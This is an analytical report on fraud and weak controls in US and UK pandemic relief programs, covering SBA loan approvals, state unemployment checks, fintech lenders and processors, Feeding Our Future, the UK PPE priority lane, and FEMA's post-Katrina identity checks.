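That does not mean individuals filed more than half of the false applications. One person acting alone could have filed hundreds, while a conspiracy might involve only two relatives and one fraudulent loan. Convictions probably also overrepresent Americans who applied in their own names, because prosecutors can find them more easily than someone filing from abroad. Individual opportunists could therefore have been most of the offenders but filed less than half of the false applications.

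In 2024 two students at Stellenbosch University found large numbers of false applications for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, a monthly payment introduced during the pandemic. The volume suggests that somebody organized the filing, but does not show whether people or scripts completed the forms.

Hired typists matter to an agency choosing its defenses, even if bots filed most of the claims. A test that blocks only software would not have stopped the typists in Washington, and Asuncion's comparison of costs suggests that fraudsters could switch to hand filing cheaply. A search for shared email accounts or bank details could link the claims whether people or software filed them.

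## Why did US agencies approve so many false applications?

Many of the false applications showed obvious signs of fraud, such as a single email address on dozens of claims, yet agencies paid them. Congress had ruled out some checks that might have stopped them. Managers dropped others to save time, and agencies lacked the staff and computing capacity to run some of the rest.

### Batch approvals at the SBA

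Before the pandemic, the SBA received about 65,000 disaster loan applications in an average year. On March 31, 2020, it received more than 680,000. Its application website had crashed repeatedly that month, and an upgrade may have exposed details from more than 7,900 applications to other users. The agency closed the site to COVID-19 applicants and turned to a contractor, whose subcontractor began receiving applications within days.

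SBA OIG's *Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020) explains how the new system worked. Software compared each application with public records and looked for signs of fraud, such as an invalid bank account. It then checked the applicant's credit and sent the SBA a recommendation to approve or decline, along with any warnings. The subcontractor's staff did not read each application, so SBA employees were the only human check.

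Under the SBA's usual "Rule of Two", at least two employees must approve a loan. For COVID-19 EIDL, the software grouped applications without major problems into batches of 25 to 50, and one team leader approved each batch with little or no vetting. A batch could include applications even if the system had failed to confirm the business's registration. Managers also set hourly targets of at least four decisions for a loan officer and 10 to 12 for a team leader, which left the team leader five or six minutes for each decision.

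Staff approved some applications despite the software's warnings. One applicant submitted 38 applications, which the software marked as possible fraud or duplicates. Different loan officers handled some of them, and the SBA paid at least two, totaling $384,600.

The SBA replied that the software was the first reviewer and the team leader the second, and that an algorithm can spot patterns across applications better than a person reading one file at a time. This is reasonable in principle, but the system had gaps. The subcontractor estimated that 40 percent of banks collected too little customer information for it to verify an account. In August 2020, the SBA also found that the feature for linking related applications did not work consistently.

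The SBA made a better case that the warnings themselves could be misleading. It looked into the ten internet addresses with the most approved loans and found an innocent explanation for each. Nine belonged to businesses, such as law firms and accountants, that had helped clients apply. The busiest, with 245 loans, belonged to the Wi-Fi network of a religious or cultural center in Brooklyn. Rejecting every flagged application would have hurt honest businesses. But the SBA investigated these addresses, partly by telephoning borrowers, only after its inspector general had criticized the loans. Team leaders had five minutes per application, which was too little time for such checks.

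On August 10, 2020, the inspector general briefed the head of the SBA on the problems. That day the agency curtailed batch approvals and told staff to resolve every warning before deciding on a loan. By the end of July, it had already approved about 3.2 million loans, roughly four-fifths of the eventual total.

### Checks that Congress removed

Before the pandemic, the SBA obtained disaster loan applicants' tax records directly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Officials told GAO that this was their main protection against fraud, because the records showed whether a business was real and how much it earned. The CARES Act restricted the practice for the COVID-19 EIDL program. Congress lifted the restriction on December 27, 2020, but the SBA did not begin using tax records until April 2021.

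The law does not explain all of the missing checks. In the week or so before the Act passed, the SBA used internal memos to drop its requirement that businesses submit tax returns. It also lowered the minimum credit score two days before the president signed the Act, then restored it in April. An official told SBA OIG that both changes were "policy decisions" and gave no further explanation.

The Act took away the SBA's best source of information about applicants. The Republican-led House Small Business Committee later wrote that the Act had forced the SBA to lend on credit scores alone, but according to the SBA OIG, the agency could also have used an alternative method to judge whether an applicant could repay.

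The SBA also could not compare loans with tax records after approving them. Officials told GAO that they needed borrowers' permission to do this, and the original application had not asked for it. A consent clause would have allowed the later comparison, but the agency had little reason to add one while the law restricted such checks.

The SBA also had no legal access to the Social Security Administration's identity data. When the PRAC compared loans with those data, it found $5.4 billion in potentially fraudulent loans linked to questionable Social Security numbers.

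The SBA staff who approved loans could not see which businesses had registered for tax too late, because they did not have the registration dates. The agency said it had asked the IRS for the dates several times, and complained that its own inspector general had them but would not share them. The inspector general answered that its data agreement with the Treasury did not allow it to.

### The SBA's four-step process

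The SBA later described its defenses as a four-step process of automated screening, data analysis, human review and referral to its inspector general. However, the agency added the steps at different times, and some examined only loans it had already paid out.

| Step | COVID-19 EIDL | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | Basic software from April 2020; tax records and Do Not Pay from April 2021 | Only a search for duplicates in 2020; 19 fraud-detection rules for new loans from January 2021 |
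| Data analysis | From April 2021, but not required before approval | Machine learning from November 2020, on loans already paid |
| Human review | Risk teams for suspicious cases from June 2020; staff review of all applications after August 2020 | Contractor reviews from August 2020 |
| Referral to the inspector general | Throughout, with fuller details from December 2020 | About 54,000 loans, each with a case memo |

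GAO found that the SBA had disbursed over $210 billion in COVID-19 EIDL money, about 55 percent of the eventual $385 billion, before the full process was in place in mid-2021. The SBA had approved over $525 billion in PPP money, about 66 percent of the $800 billion total, by January 2021.

By number of loans, the SBA had by then approved about 97 percent of COVID-19 EIDL but only 44 percent of PPP. The new screening therefore came after most COVID-19 EIDL borrowers had already entered the program. The last 3 percent of loans could hardly have accounted for the remaining $175 billion, so much of that money probably went to existing borrowers as loan increases. In PPP, more than half of the loans, most of them smaller, still had to pass the new screening.

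The SBA also ran its new PPP screening on 5.1 million loans from 2020, which flagged about 2 million of them at least once. To reduce this backlog, the SBA's contractor trained a machine learning model on 20,000 loans that people had already reviewed, then used it to sort 129,000 others by whether they needed more analysis. Based on the results, the contractor recommended that the SBA forgive about 92,000 flagged loans without a human review.

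Only 275 of the 20,000 training loans had needed more analysis. A model that labeled every loan safe would have agreed with the reviewers almost 99 percent of the time, so high overall accuracy would be weak evidence that the tool could catch fraud. The tool may still have saved staff from examining thousands of harmless loans, but it could not stop a payment because the SBA did not use it on new applications.

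### What the finished process missed

Do Not Pay, the Treasury's checking service, failed in different ways in the COVID-19 EIDL program and PPP. The SBA's inspector general sampled 278 EIDL loans and grants to borrowers on the service's lists and, according to GAO, found no warnings about them in the SBA's system, partly because the agency had not compared applicants with every available list. In PPP the warnings did appear, but the inspector general judged that staff had wrongly cleared 92 of the 176 it sampled. It estimated that the SBA had forgiven more than $1.4 billion in flagged PPP loans without verifying that the borrowers were eligible.

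Tax records did not prevent every improper payment. The inspector general examined ten COVID-19 EIDL payments that the SBA approved after it started using the records, and concluded that the agency should not have made four of them. Ten payments are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the finding shows that staff could have the right record and still approve the wrong applicant.

GAO reviewed ten fraud convictions in which the offender got the money after the process was in place. One offender received $346,600 in December 2021 for a supposed nonprofit, using an invented profit and loss statement. The SBA had flagged the application for several reasons, including missing tax records, but staff cleared the warnings after talking to the applicant and accepting more documents. In another case, a man serving a state prison sentence applied for two PPP loans in April 2021 for a business that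 did not exist. He received about $41,000, and the SBA forgave both loans.

GAO's cases show that the SBA could obtain a warning and then rely on the applicant to explain it. GAO chose cases that had got past the SBA's checks, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the process failed. In January 2022, the PRAC found a similar weakness in PPP, concluding that the new screening would probably not have caught a typical fraud because it could not detect forged documents.

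The last step was for the SBA to refer suspect applications to its inspector general, but about 2 million of the almost 3 million COVID-19 EIDL referrals were unusable. GAO found that the two offices had never agreed on what a referral should contain or how to send it. Some arrived as spreadsheets and others by email. PPP referrals worked better because staff had to enter each one on a standard form. Of the COVID-19 EIDL referrals, 2.46 million concerned applications that the SBA had already blocked. The other 520,000 involved money that the SBA had paid out, and the poor referrals made it harder for investigators to find these cases and recover the money.

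### State unemployment systems

State unemployment agencies faced a similar surge, often with older equipment. MeriTalk SLG reports that Washington State, which rarely received more than 10,000 claims a week, got 180,000 in one week of March 2020.

Over half of the states were still using outdated computer systems in February 2021, according to Nextgov's *Tech woes and fraud top the list of unemployment system issues* (2021). Oklahoma's system could not run automated checks for false claims. Parts of Oregon's system dated from the 1990s, and the state was in the middle of replacing it when the pandemic began.

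The old software was also part of the reason Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits in 2020. Many state systems could not calculate a supplement based on each person's earnings. Amy Simon, who had helped lead the Labor Department's employment agency in early 2020, told Congress that the flat payment was a key driver of fraud when combined with weeks of backdated benefits (*Testimony of Amy Simon*, 2023). PUA covered unemployment as far back as January 27, 2020. Six backdated weeks at PUA's average benefit of $232, plus the supplement, came to almost $5,000, and a thief could receive it before anyone noticed the claim.

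MeriTalk reports that the Labor Department paid $131 billion under PUA's self-certification rules in 2020, before stronger identity checks took effect in 2021. Simon considered self-certification so easy to abuse that it amounted to "having almost no standard".

States could still check applicants' identities under the CARES Act, but their use of these checks varied widely. In a GAO survey, 35 percent of responding states said they had verified government-issued identification for PUA in April 2020, and about 19 percent said they had used an outside identity-checking service. Some states may have done both. At their peaks, these shares were 85 and 79 percent, respectively. GAO did not verify the answers, and some states may have checked only some of their claims.

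*COVID-19* (DOL OIG, 2021), an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general, found that 20 of 50 states had not done all the data comparisons the department required, such as checking claimants against wage records and a national list of new hires. The department issued the requirements in May 2020, when many states were already paying PUA claims. Simon thought it understandable that states under so much pressure to pay had skipped the comparisons.

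Some states later introduced a check but applied it only to new claims. GAO warned that these states could keep paying false claims they had approved before the check existed. This was a design mistake, because the states could also have run the check on existing claims.

### How much could the agencies have avoided?

The agencies' strongest defense is that elected officials had told them to hurry. The CARES Act let COVID-19 EIDL applicants request an advance within three days of applying. In April 2020, the White House budget office instructed federal agencies to put speed first. States faced similar pressure from Congress, governors and state legislatures, according to a congressional report covered in Route Fifty's *States were not prepared to face COVID-era UI fraud, congressional report says* (2024). The House Small Business Committee concluded that Congress had put too much weight on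 speed and too little on the risk of fraud.

The SBA was also short of staff. A single 15-minute review of each of the 14 million COVID-19 EIDL applications that arrived by July 2020 would have taken 3.5 million hours. The agency's disaster office had about 3,500 employees and contractors in late March, and they would have needed 25 weeks of full-time work to do those reviews, even without answering any of the 10.9 million phone calls that came in. By the end of July the office had grown to more than 9,000 people, but many of them had to learn the job during the emergency.

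Relief still took weeks to arrive, even with relaxed checks. The SBA took an average of 49 days to fund the loans it had paid by the end of July. States took an average of 38 days from the passage of the CARES Act to make their first PUA payment. Much of the delay came from setting up new programs and working through queues. Adding a second human reviewer would have made those queues much longer. An automated comparison with tax or wage records would not necessarily have done so, if the agency had legal access to the records and a system that could run the comparison.

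The agencies also had early warnings. DOL OIG's *CARES Act*, an advisory report from April 21, 2020, listed state preparedness among its concerns about the new unemployment programs. Nine days later, the SBA's inspector general reminded the agency that inexperienced staff had caused problems in earlier disasters and that the SBA had made loans without fully checking whether borrowers could repay.

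The SBA's response in August 2020 is the clearest evidence that it could have avoided some of the losses. It curtailed batch approvals on the day of the inspector general's briefing, four months before Congress changed the law on tax records. It could have done so between mid-April and mid-June, when it closed its website to most new applicants. Staff still had millions of applications to process, but they did not need a new law or database to investigate the warnings they already had.

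## How did lenders, suppliers and nonprofits capture relief money?

Lenders, suppliers and nonprofits that governments relied on to deliver relief captured some of the money, so stricter checks on applicants would not have saved all of it. Thieves who file claims in bulk have to pass as jobless workers or struggling businesses, but these organizations can divert money under their own names. Checking their identity therefore reveals nothing wrong. An agency has to find out whether the lender really reviewed the loan, or whether the nonprofit served the meals it claimed for.

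### A lender's profit on one loan

The SBA guaranteed PPP loans in full and paid lenders a fee for each one. In 2020 the fee was 5 percent on loans of up to $350,000 and a smaller percentage on larger ones. Congress changed the formula that December, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. For loans of $50,000 or less, the fee became $2,500 or half the loan, whichever was smaller.

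| Loan | Fee in 2020 | Fee in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $250 | $2,500 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The higher fee gave lenders a reason to serve very small businesses, because a $250 fee might not have covered the cost of helping a self-employed hairdresser apply. But the higher fee also let a lender earn as much from a $5,000 loan as from a $50,000 one, so profits depended on how many loans it made.

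Suppose that in 2021 one in four applicants for a $20,000 loan is lying, and the lender collects a $2,500 fee on each loan it approves. A lender that spends $50 on a quick check and approves everyone earns $2,450 per application. A lender that spends $200 on a careful review and rejects every liar collects the fee on only three applications in four, so it earns an average of $1,675 per application, $775 less than the first lender.

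Without the guarantee, and if the borrowers who lied never repaid, the careless lender would lose an average of $5,000 per loan to fraud, for a net loss of $2,550. The careful lender would still earn $1,675. Its review would have paid for itself, but the guarantee made it an expense.

The SBA let lenders rely on borrowers' signed statements and did not hold them responsible for borrowers' lies. But it could refuse to honor its guarantee if lenders failed to review payroll documents in good faith or follow rules against money laundering. That threat worked only if lenders expected the SBA to look closely at loans it had already guaranteed.

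### Which lenders made the suspicious loans?

In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, University of Texas at Austin finance researchers Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) tested whether suspicious loans were more common at online lenders, often called fintechs, than at traditional banks. They compared the SBA's public loan data with sources such as state business registries.

They looked for four main warning signs: a company missing from the business registries, several loans to the same home address, a loan that implied unusually high pay for the industry and area, and an employee count that conflicted with what the business had told the COVID-19 EIDL program. Many borrowers had claimed ten employees on their EIDL applications but only themselves on their PPP applications.

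*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022), given to a House subcommittee, reported that 1.41 million of 11.5 million loans had at least one of these signs, and that the flagged loans were worth $64.2 billion. This total matches the SBA inspector general's $64 billion estimate for PPP, but the agreement means little because the total rose to $117.3 billion when the researchers loosened one threshold and counted loans that exceeded the number of businesses in census data.

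McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that 23 percent of fintech loans were flagged as suspicious. The American Bankers Association, which represents banks that compete with fintechs, notes that fintechs made 32.5 percent of the loans in the study and 60.9 percent of the suspicious ones. Together, these figures imply that about 7 percent of traditional lenders' loans were flagged.

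Some of the patterns are hard to explain innocently. The researchers found 938 loans in downtown Chicago for "miscellaneous crop farming", each for exactly $20,000. In 2021, suspicious lending by fintechs reached four times its initial level. Haste is a weaker excuse for those later loans, since lenders had had months to improve their checks.

Two fintechs, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, so online lending did not have to be careless. Griffin pointed out that both had established reputations and many existing customers before the pandemic.

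Several lenders disputed the study when the first draft appeared in August 2021. In American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*, Cross River Bank said that its fraud checks "far exceeded" the government's requirements and that opening its program to new customers had helped save over 1.4 million jobs. Harvest Small Business Finance said it had systems to catch fraud and objected to being called a fintech. Capital Plus complained that the researchers had counted loans it never made, and said it had declined more than 20 percent of the loans the SBA listed as approved or funded.

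The most detailed critique is Dominitz (2022), *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud*, which was funded by Blueacorn, a company that processed PPP applications for lenders. Almost all businesses that borrowed through Blueacorn's main lending partners reported a single job, and over 90 percent gave a home address. Dominitz argued that the warning signs were more likely to flag such businesses whether or not they were honest. For instance, several self-employed relatives sharing a house could look like one person applying repeatedly. Dominitz also found that the SBA had removed almost 300,000 loans from its data between June 2021 and January 2022, probably because the lenders had canceled them. About 40 percent of these loans came from Blueacorn's partners.

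These are good reasons to doubt the study's totals, but weaker reasons to doubt the gap between lenders. The count of suspicious loans changed from 1.8 million in the first draft to 2.1 million and then 1.5 million in later ones. Griffin testified that fintechs had higher rates of suspicious loans for every type of borrower, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the loans. Dominitz is right that the study cannot establish how many flagged borrowers committed fraud.

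### Womply and Blueacorn

Many companies that handled PPP applications did not lend any money. Womply and Blueacorn collected applications online, screened them and passed them to lenders for a share of the fees. In findings published in December 2022, the Select Subcommittee's staff calculated that the two companies had facilitated nearly a third of all PPP loans funded in 2021.

Blueacorn reviewed about 1.7 million loans and received more than $1 billion in fees, or roughly $640 per loan. It spent $8.6 million on fraud prevention, about $5 per loan, and another $13.7 million on checking eligibility. It paid about $666 million to a marketing firm controlled by members of its senior leadership and nearly $300 million in profit to its owners. Former reviewers said that they had received little training and that managers expected them to finish each application in under 30 seconds.

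Womply earned only $3 million in the first round of PPP, when it referred applicants to lenders. After it took on screening as well, lenders paid it over $2 billion. One of its partners described its systems as "put together with duct tape and gum", and another warned that Womply was forwarding applications with obviously false information. Womply also received more than $5 million in PPP loans, but it was ineligible and the SBA later made it repay them.

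Applicants could choose where to apply, so a company with weak checks could attract more fraud. Police in Florida recorded members of drug gangs discussing Womply and Blueacorn as places to get PPP loans.

The lenders that hired these companies remained responsible for the loans, but several admitted to the Select Subcommittee that they had no formal program for monitoring the companies. Some made only occasional spot checks. The lender, the processing company and its contractors could each earn money from a loan while leaving careful review to someone else.

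Blueacorn's founders, Nathan Reis and Stephanie Hockridge, each received a ten-year prison sentence in late 2025. They had offered some borrowers a personal service called "VIPPP". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Co-Founder of Paycheck Protection Program Lender Service Provider Sentenced* describes how Hockridge and others fabricated payroll, tax and bank records to get these borrowers larger loans, then charged them a percentage of the money. Reis pleaded guilty to conspiracy. A jury convicted Hockridge of conspiracy but acquitted her of four counts of wire fraud, according to Banking Dive.

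The criminal case covered only a tiny part of Blueacorn's business. NTD's *Blueacorn Co-Founder Sentenced to 10 Years for $65 Million COVID-19 Relief Fraud* (2025) reports more than 530 fraudulent loans and over $65 million in losses, or about $120,000 per loan. But fewer than 1 percent of the loans from Blueacorn's main partners exceeded $25,000. Most of the company's fees came from loans of $25,000 or less, and it could collect those fees without forging anything.

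People disagree about who is to blame. The Select Subcommittee, which had a Democratic majority, criticized both the companies and the Trump administration's management of PPP. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure* blames the government more, because a full guarantee left lenders little reason to assess risk. In September 2020, the head of policy at Kabbage, another fintech, also blamed the government, writing privately that the SBA's rules had created the fraud.

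The guarantee explains why lenders were tempted, but they did not all respond the same way. Bluevine, a fintech that also started with a lot of fraud, worked with Celtic Bank, which continuously monitored Bluevine's controls and pressed it to add new software and human reviews. Fraud incidents then fell steeply. Celtic Bank had the same guarantee as other lenders, but it also answered to federal regulators and had a long-standing relationship with Bluevine.

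Samuel Kruger, one of the Texas researchers, argues that middlemen should bear some of the cost of fraud. In the example above, the lender would be better off approving everyone than reviewing applications carefully unless it bore at least about 16 percent of the losses. But lenders exposed to losses might also turn away honest applicants with thin records, such as new businesses and the self-employed.

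### Kabbage

Kabbage, an online lender in Atlanta, was short of cash when the pandemic began. It facilitated more than $7 billion in PPP loans between April and August 2020 and received over $217 million in fees. That October it sold most of its assets to American Express, and the remaining company went bankrupt two years later.

In May 2024 that company reached two settlements with the government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kabbage Inc. Agrees to Resolve Allegations*, the company admitted that Kabbage had calculated many loans incorrectly. For example, Kabbage had counted employees' state and local taxes twice and included pay above the program's limit of $100,000 per employee. The claim that Kabbage had cut back its vetting to collect more fees remained an allegation. The settlements gave the government a claim of up to $120 million in the bankruptcy, but the amount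 it recovers depends on what is left for creditors.

Identity checks could not have prevented the losses from Kabbage's calculation errors. The government says the tax error alone inflated more than 53,000 loans by a total of $111 million. Many of these borrowers may have been real businesses with real employees and honest paperwork, but Kabbage calculated their loans incorrectly and lent them too much.

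The government sued three former Kabbage executives in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2024) quotes an employee who called PPP a "money making machine" with "no risk of loss". It alleges that Spencer Robinson, the head of strategy, aimed to keep processing costs below $50 a loan, and that another employee warned that a quarter of applicants were fraudulent. The lending example above uses these two figures and the same logic.

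Before the pandemic, Kabbage used a tool that connected to a customer's bank account and showed who owned it. The complaint also says executives removed this tool from the approval process because it slowed applications, even though staff warned of more fraud. It says they postponed most human reviews until after Kabbage had submitted the loan to the SBA. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, although many are based on the company's own messages.

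### Feeding Our Future

In a meal program, the government often pays an organization for meals it says it has served to children. The children do not apply, so there is no applicant's identity to check, and the main question is whether anyone served the meals.

Feeding Our Future was a Minnesota nonprofit that passed federal child nutrition money to meal sites. During the pandemic, the government let families take food home instead of requiring children to eat on site. That helped when schools were closed, but it made it harder for inspectors to count the children.

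The Washington Times (2026) reports that the nonprofit paid $243 million to businesses that claimed to feed tens of thousands of children a day. The businesses kept almost all of the money and paid kickbacks to Aimee Bock, the nonprofit's executive director. One supposed meal site was an event hall in Minneapolis, whose operator later received 43 months in prison.

Bock's organization stood between the government and the sites and could have questioned implausible claims, but the kickbacks gave her a reason to approve them. CBS News' *Feeding Our Future fraud ringleader Aimee Bock sentenced to 41+ years* reports that a jury convicted Bock in 2025 on charges that included conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit bribery.

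In May 2026 a judge sentenced Aimee Bock to 500 months (41 years and 8 months) in prison and ordered her to repay nearly $243 million. Prosecutors had asked for 50 years and her lawyers for no more than 37 months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Feeding Our Future ringleader Aimee Bock sentenced to 41 years* (2026). Bock had blamed state and federal officials in interviews before she apologized in court.

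Prosecutors have indicted 78 people in the case. On August 18, 2026, the IRS's *Lakeville man is 23rd defendant to be sentenced in Feeding Our Future* (2026) reported a 78-month sentence for Abdinasir Mahamed Abshir, who had also approached a witness during Bock's trial. Officials value the scheme at $250 million, while Sahan Journal (2026), a Minnesota news outlet, uses an estimate of $400 million. The repayment order is a more reliable guide to the amount the government can attribute to Bock.

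### Britain's high-priority lane

In spring 2020 the British government urgently needed masks, gowns and other protective equipment, and thousands of companies offered to supply them. Officials set up a separate "high-priority lane", which became better known as the VIP lane, for offers recommended by ministers' offices, members of Parliament, senior health service staff and other officials.

Officials justified the priority lane on the grounds that referred offers were more credible or more urgent, according to the National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Offers in both lanes went through checks on the supplier and its products. According to the auditors' figures, which Local Government Lawyer gives in full, 47 of 493 suppliers in the priority lane won contracts (9.5 percent), compared with 104 of 14,892 in the ordinary lane (0.7 percent).

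A supplier in the priority lane was almost 14 times as likely to win a contract as one outside it. That gap alone does not prove favoritism, because referred offers should have succeeded more often if the people making referrals had weeded out hopeless ones. But members of Parliament are not obviously qualified to judge surgical gowns, and a good supplier with no political contacts had no equal way of getting officials' attention.

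In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the use of the lane was unlawful because it gave some suppliers an unfair advantage. The judge also found that the two suppliers in the case would probably have won their contracts anyway.

In July 2026, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials but criticized the lane as unfair, according to MLex's *UK Covid inquiry presses need for accountability, transparency in procurement* (2026). Former health secretary Matt Hancock and former minister Michael Gove defended the lane throughout the hearings.

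*UK procurement unprepared for pandemic, Covid Inquiry finds* (Healthcare Management) reports that the inquiry also found almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion spent on protective equipment had been wasted. The government estimated fraud losses at £256 million, according to *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds* (McKeon, 2026). If that estimate is even roughly right, fraud accounts for only a few percent of the waste. Favoritism cannot explain all of the rest either, since more than twice as many suppliers won contracts through the ordinary lane. A UK parliamentary committee pointed to rushed and risky contracting, which left the government with £4 billion of equipment that the health service could not use.

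In October 2025 the High Court ordered PPE Medpro, the best-known supplier from the lane, to repay about £122 million for surgical gowns that did not meet the contract's sterility requirements. The inquiry has withheld its chapter on the company while a criminal investigation continues.

Geoghegan and Corderoy (2026) published a full list of referrals that October in *More than 30 senior Tories named in new Covid PPE ‘VIP lane’*, after a five-year fight for the records. The list named eight members of the cabinet. A referral is not evidence of wrongdoing, but if the list had been published while the government was still buying, outsiders could have checked whether referred suppliers were really better.

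### Who benefited legally?

Businesses with an existing bank relationship also had an advantage in PPP, even when they and their lenders followed every rule. The first round of money ran out within two weeks, so a business without such a relationship could easily have missed it. Large banks made over 90 percent of their PPP loans to existing clients, compared with about 30 percent for fintechs, according to Federal Reserve findings cited in Future Nexus' *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program*. Fintechs made only 1.4 percent of loans in the first week.

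Several studies summarized in a 2021 draft by Griffin and colleagues found that access to the money depended partly on whether owners knew about the program, how close they were to a bank branch and whether they had personal connections at a bank. João Granja and co-authors found little relationship between how hard COVID-19 had hit a region and how much PPP money it received.

Banks that served their own customers first were not committing fraud. They already held these customers' records, which made checks faster and probably more reliable. But by allowing this, the government in effect gave priority to existing bank customers, regardless of need.

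Much of the money also went to businesses that would have kept their workers anyway. David Autor and co-authors estimated that PPP raised employment at participating firms by 2 to 4.5 percent, and Granja's team also found small effects. A typical loan in 2020 covered two and a half months of payroll, so a firm with 100 employees could receive enough to pay all of them for that long, while the loan saved perhaps two to five jobs. Raj Chetty and co-authors estimated the cost at $377,000 per job saved.

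These estimates measure jobs, so they leave out other benefits, such as helping a restaurant pay its rent and avoid closing. They still suggest that owners and creditors gained more than workers at risk of losing their jobs. Congress chose to fund whole payrolls, and a firm could legally accept the money without showing it would otherwise have laid anyone off.

Fintechs improved access in some ways by lending more in areas with fewer banks, lower incomes and larger minority populations. Restricting PPP to established banks might have reduced fraud, but it would also have excluded some of the businesses that had the most trouble getting help.

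### What did software change?

Software mattered most in PPP, where it let a few companies handle very large numbers of applications without hiring staff in proportion. Kabbage boasted in August 2020 that it had processed over 75 percent of its approved applications, and more than 90 percent of those from self-employed people, without human review. The government says Kabbage had only six or seven fraud analysts. Because the SBA paid a fee for each loan, every additional approval brought these companies more money at very little cost.

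Blueacorn was less automated than it advertised. It had promised proprietary technology, but the Select Subcommittee found that it used off-the-shelf screening software and contractors who skimmed applications by hand. Software brought in applications faster than the contractors could read them properly.

In the other two cases, personal relationships mattered more than automation. Bock took kickbacks from people she dealt with, and British suppliers got into the priority lane because someone recommended them.

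Automated lending also made it easy to relax the rules for thousands of applicants at once. According to the government's complaint, Kabbage's software gave each applicant an identity score and sent those with low scores to a human reviewer. In June 2020 the company allegedly lowered the score needed to avoid that review. It could do this without retraining staff or telling them to be less careful.

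## Did checks on US disaster aid improve after Hurricane Katrina?

FEMA's checks on household aid improved after Hurricane Katrina, but they did not protect a new program it launched in 2020. In 2005, FEMA made several of the mistakes that agencies later made during the pandemic. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita that year, it paid many people without checking their identities or addresses. Auditors then tracked its fixes through later storms.

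### Katrina and Rita

FEMA received more than 2.4 million applications for household aid after the two hurricanes, compared with 1.4 million for the whole 2004 hurricane season. To get money out quickly, it made "expedited assistance" payments of $2,000 without asking for proof of damage. By mid-December 2005, these payments accounted for $2.3 billion of the $5.4 billion it had paid.

People could apply online or by telephone, but only online applicants had to pass an identity check, according to *Expedited Assistance for Victims of Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Kutz, 2006), testimony to the Senate on GAO's early findings. A contractor compared each online applicant's name and Social Security number with public records and blocked anyone whose details did not match or whose number belonged to a dead person. The website directed blocked applicants to telephone FEMA, which did not check callers'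 identities. More than 1.5 million of the 2.5 million registrations came in by phone.

GAO investigators applied for aid online using invented people and addresses, and the website rejected every application. When they gave the same details over the phone, FEMA accepted them and sent $2,000 checks. FEMA kept no record of the people it had rejected online, so it could not recognize them when they applied by phone.

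The online check seems to have worked well on the applicants who went through it. FEMA paid thousands of applicants whose Social Security numbers belonged to dead people or did not exist, but fewer than 60 of them had registered online. Some of the others may have failed the online check and then registered by phone. FEMA officials told GAO that they had already requested identity checks for callers, but that budget constraints and other considerations had delayed the change.

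FEMA's software also flagged nearly 900,000 registrations as possible duplicates, more than a third of the total. Staff reviewed them and stopped many payments, but not all. One person received eight $2,000 payments under the same name and Social Security number, even though the software had flagged at least seven of the registrations. FEMA also wasted money through its own errors. About 5,000 of the nearly 11,000 people who received a $2,000 debit card also got the money by check or bank transfer.

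To estimate how much was paid improperly, GAO took a random sample from 2.6 million payments worth $6.3 billion. Its investigators looked for invalid Social Security numbers, duplicate applications, people who had not lived at the damaged home and false addresses. One recipient had claimed a damaged home inside a cemetery. The investigators visited properties and spoke to landlords, neighbors and postal officials. GAO's *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2006) estimated that 16 percent of payments, or about $1 billion, were improper and potentially fraudulent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $600 million to $1.4 billion.

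FEMA replied that its historical rate was only 1 to 3 percent, but that figure covered only the overpayments FEMA had caught through its own reviews and tips. FEMA also suspected that GAO had counted as improper some payments to families the storm had separated, whose members could each qualify for aid. GAO said it had allowed for this. GAO's case is stronger because it investigated each payment in its sample. Its estimate may be low, since it left out identity theft, undamaged homes and losses that insurers had already covered.

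By September 2014, FEMA had recovered only about $60 million, between 4 and 10 percent of the estimated total. It had waived another $90 million under a 2011 law that did not allow waivers in cases of fraud.

### The repairs and the 2008 test

GAO's *Expedited Assistance for Victims of Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2006) recommended that FEMA check the identities and addresses of both online and telephone applicants, and provide a quick alternative for honest people who failed the checks. FEMA extended identity checks to all applications by June 2006 and said that address checks would cover phone applicants from the same month. By 2008, FEMA also required home inspections.

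The resulting process was much like the one FEMA uses today, with automated record searches, requests for documents when a search fails, and inspections. The software also checked for signs that an address was false, such as a post office box or a business. For rental aid, an inspector had to meet the applicant and confirm the damage.

GAO tested these checks after Hurricanes Gustav and Ike struck the Gulf Coast in September 2008. GAO's *Hurricanes Gustav and Ike Disaster Assistance* (2009) describes ten false applications, all of which failed the address check at first. Five also failed the identity check. The inspection requirement stopped rental aid for nine of the ten. In one case, GAO had listed an elementary school as the applicant's home, and the inspector called from the school to ask where the applicant lived.

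The tenth application brought in just over $6,600 for rent and hotel bills. The house number did not exist, but the inspector noted that the storm had destroyed the entire street. FEMA blocked the payment because nobody had met the inspector. A caseworker then overrode the block, reasoning that someone from a destroyed street must need help immediately. FEMA told GAO that the caseworker should not have done this.

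False documents were another weakness. FEMA staff checked documents for tampering but did not otherwise verify those that seemed genuine. They accepted an invented college transcript as proof of identity. After GAO recommended random checks, FEMA began them in December 2009. FEMA's software caught a second application for the same storm but missed an identity that GAO had used for both Gustav and Ike.

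Ten applications are too few to estimate a failure rate. FEMA was also under less pressure in 2008. By March 2009 it had paid about $665 million for the two storms, compared with almost $8 billion for Katrina and Rita, and it had not repeated the general $2,000 payments.

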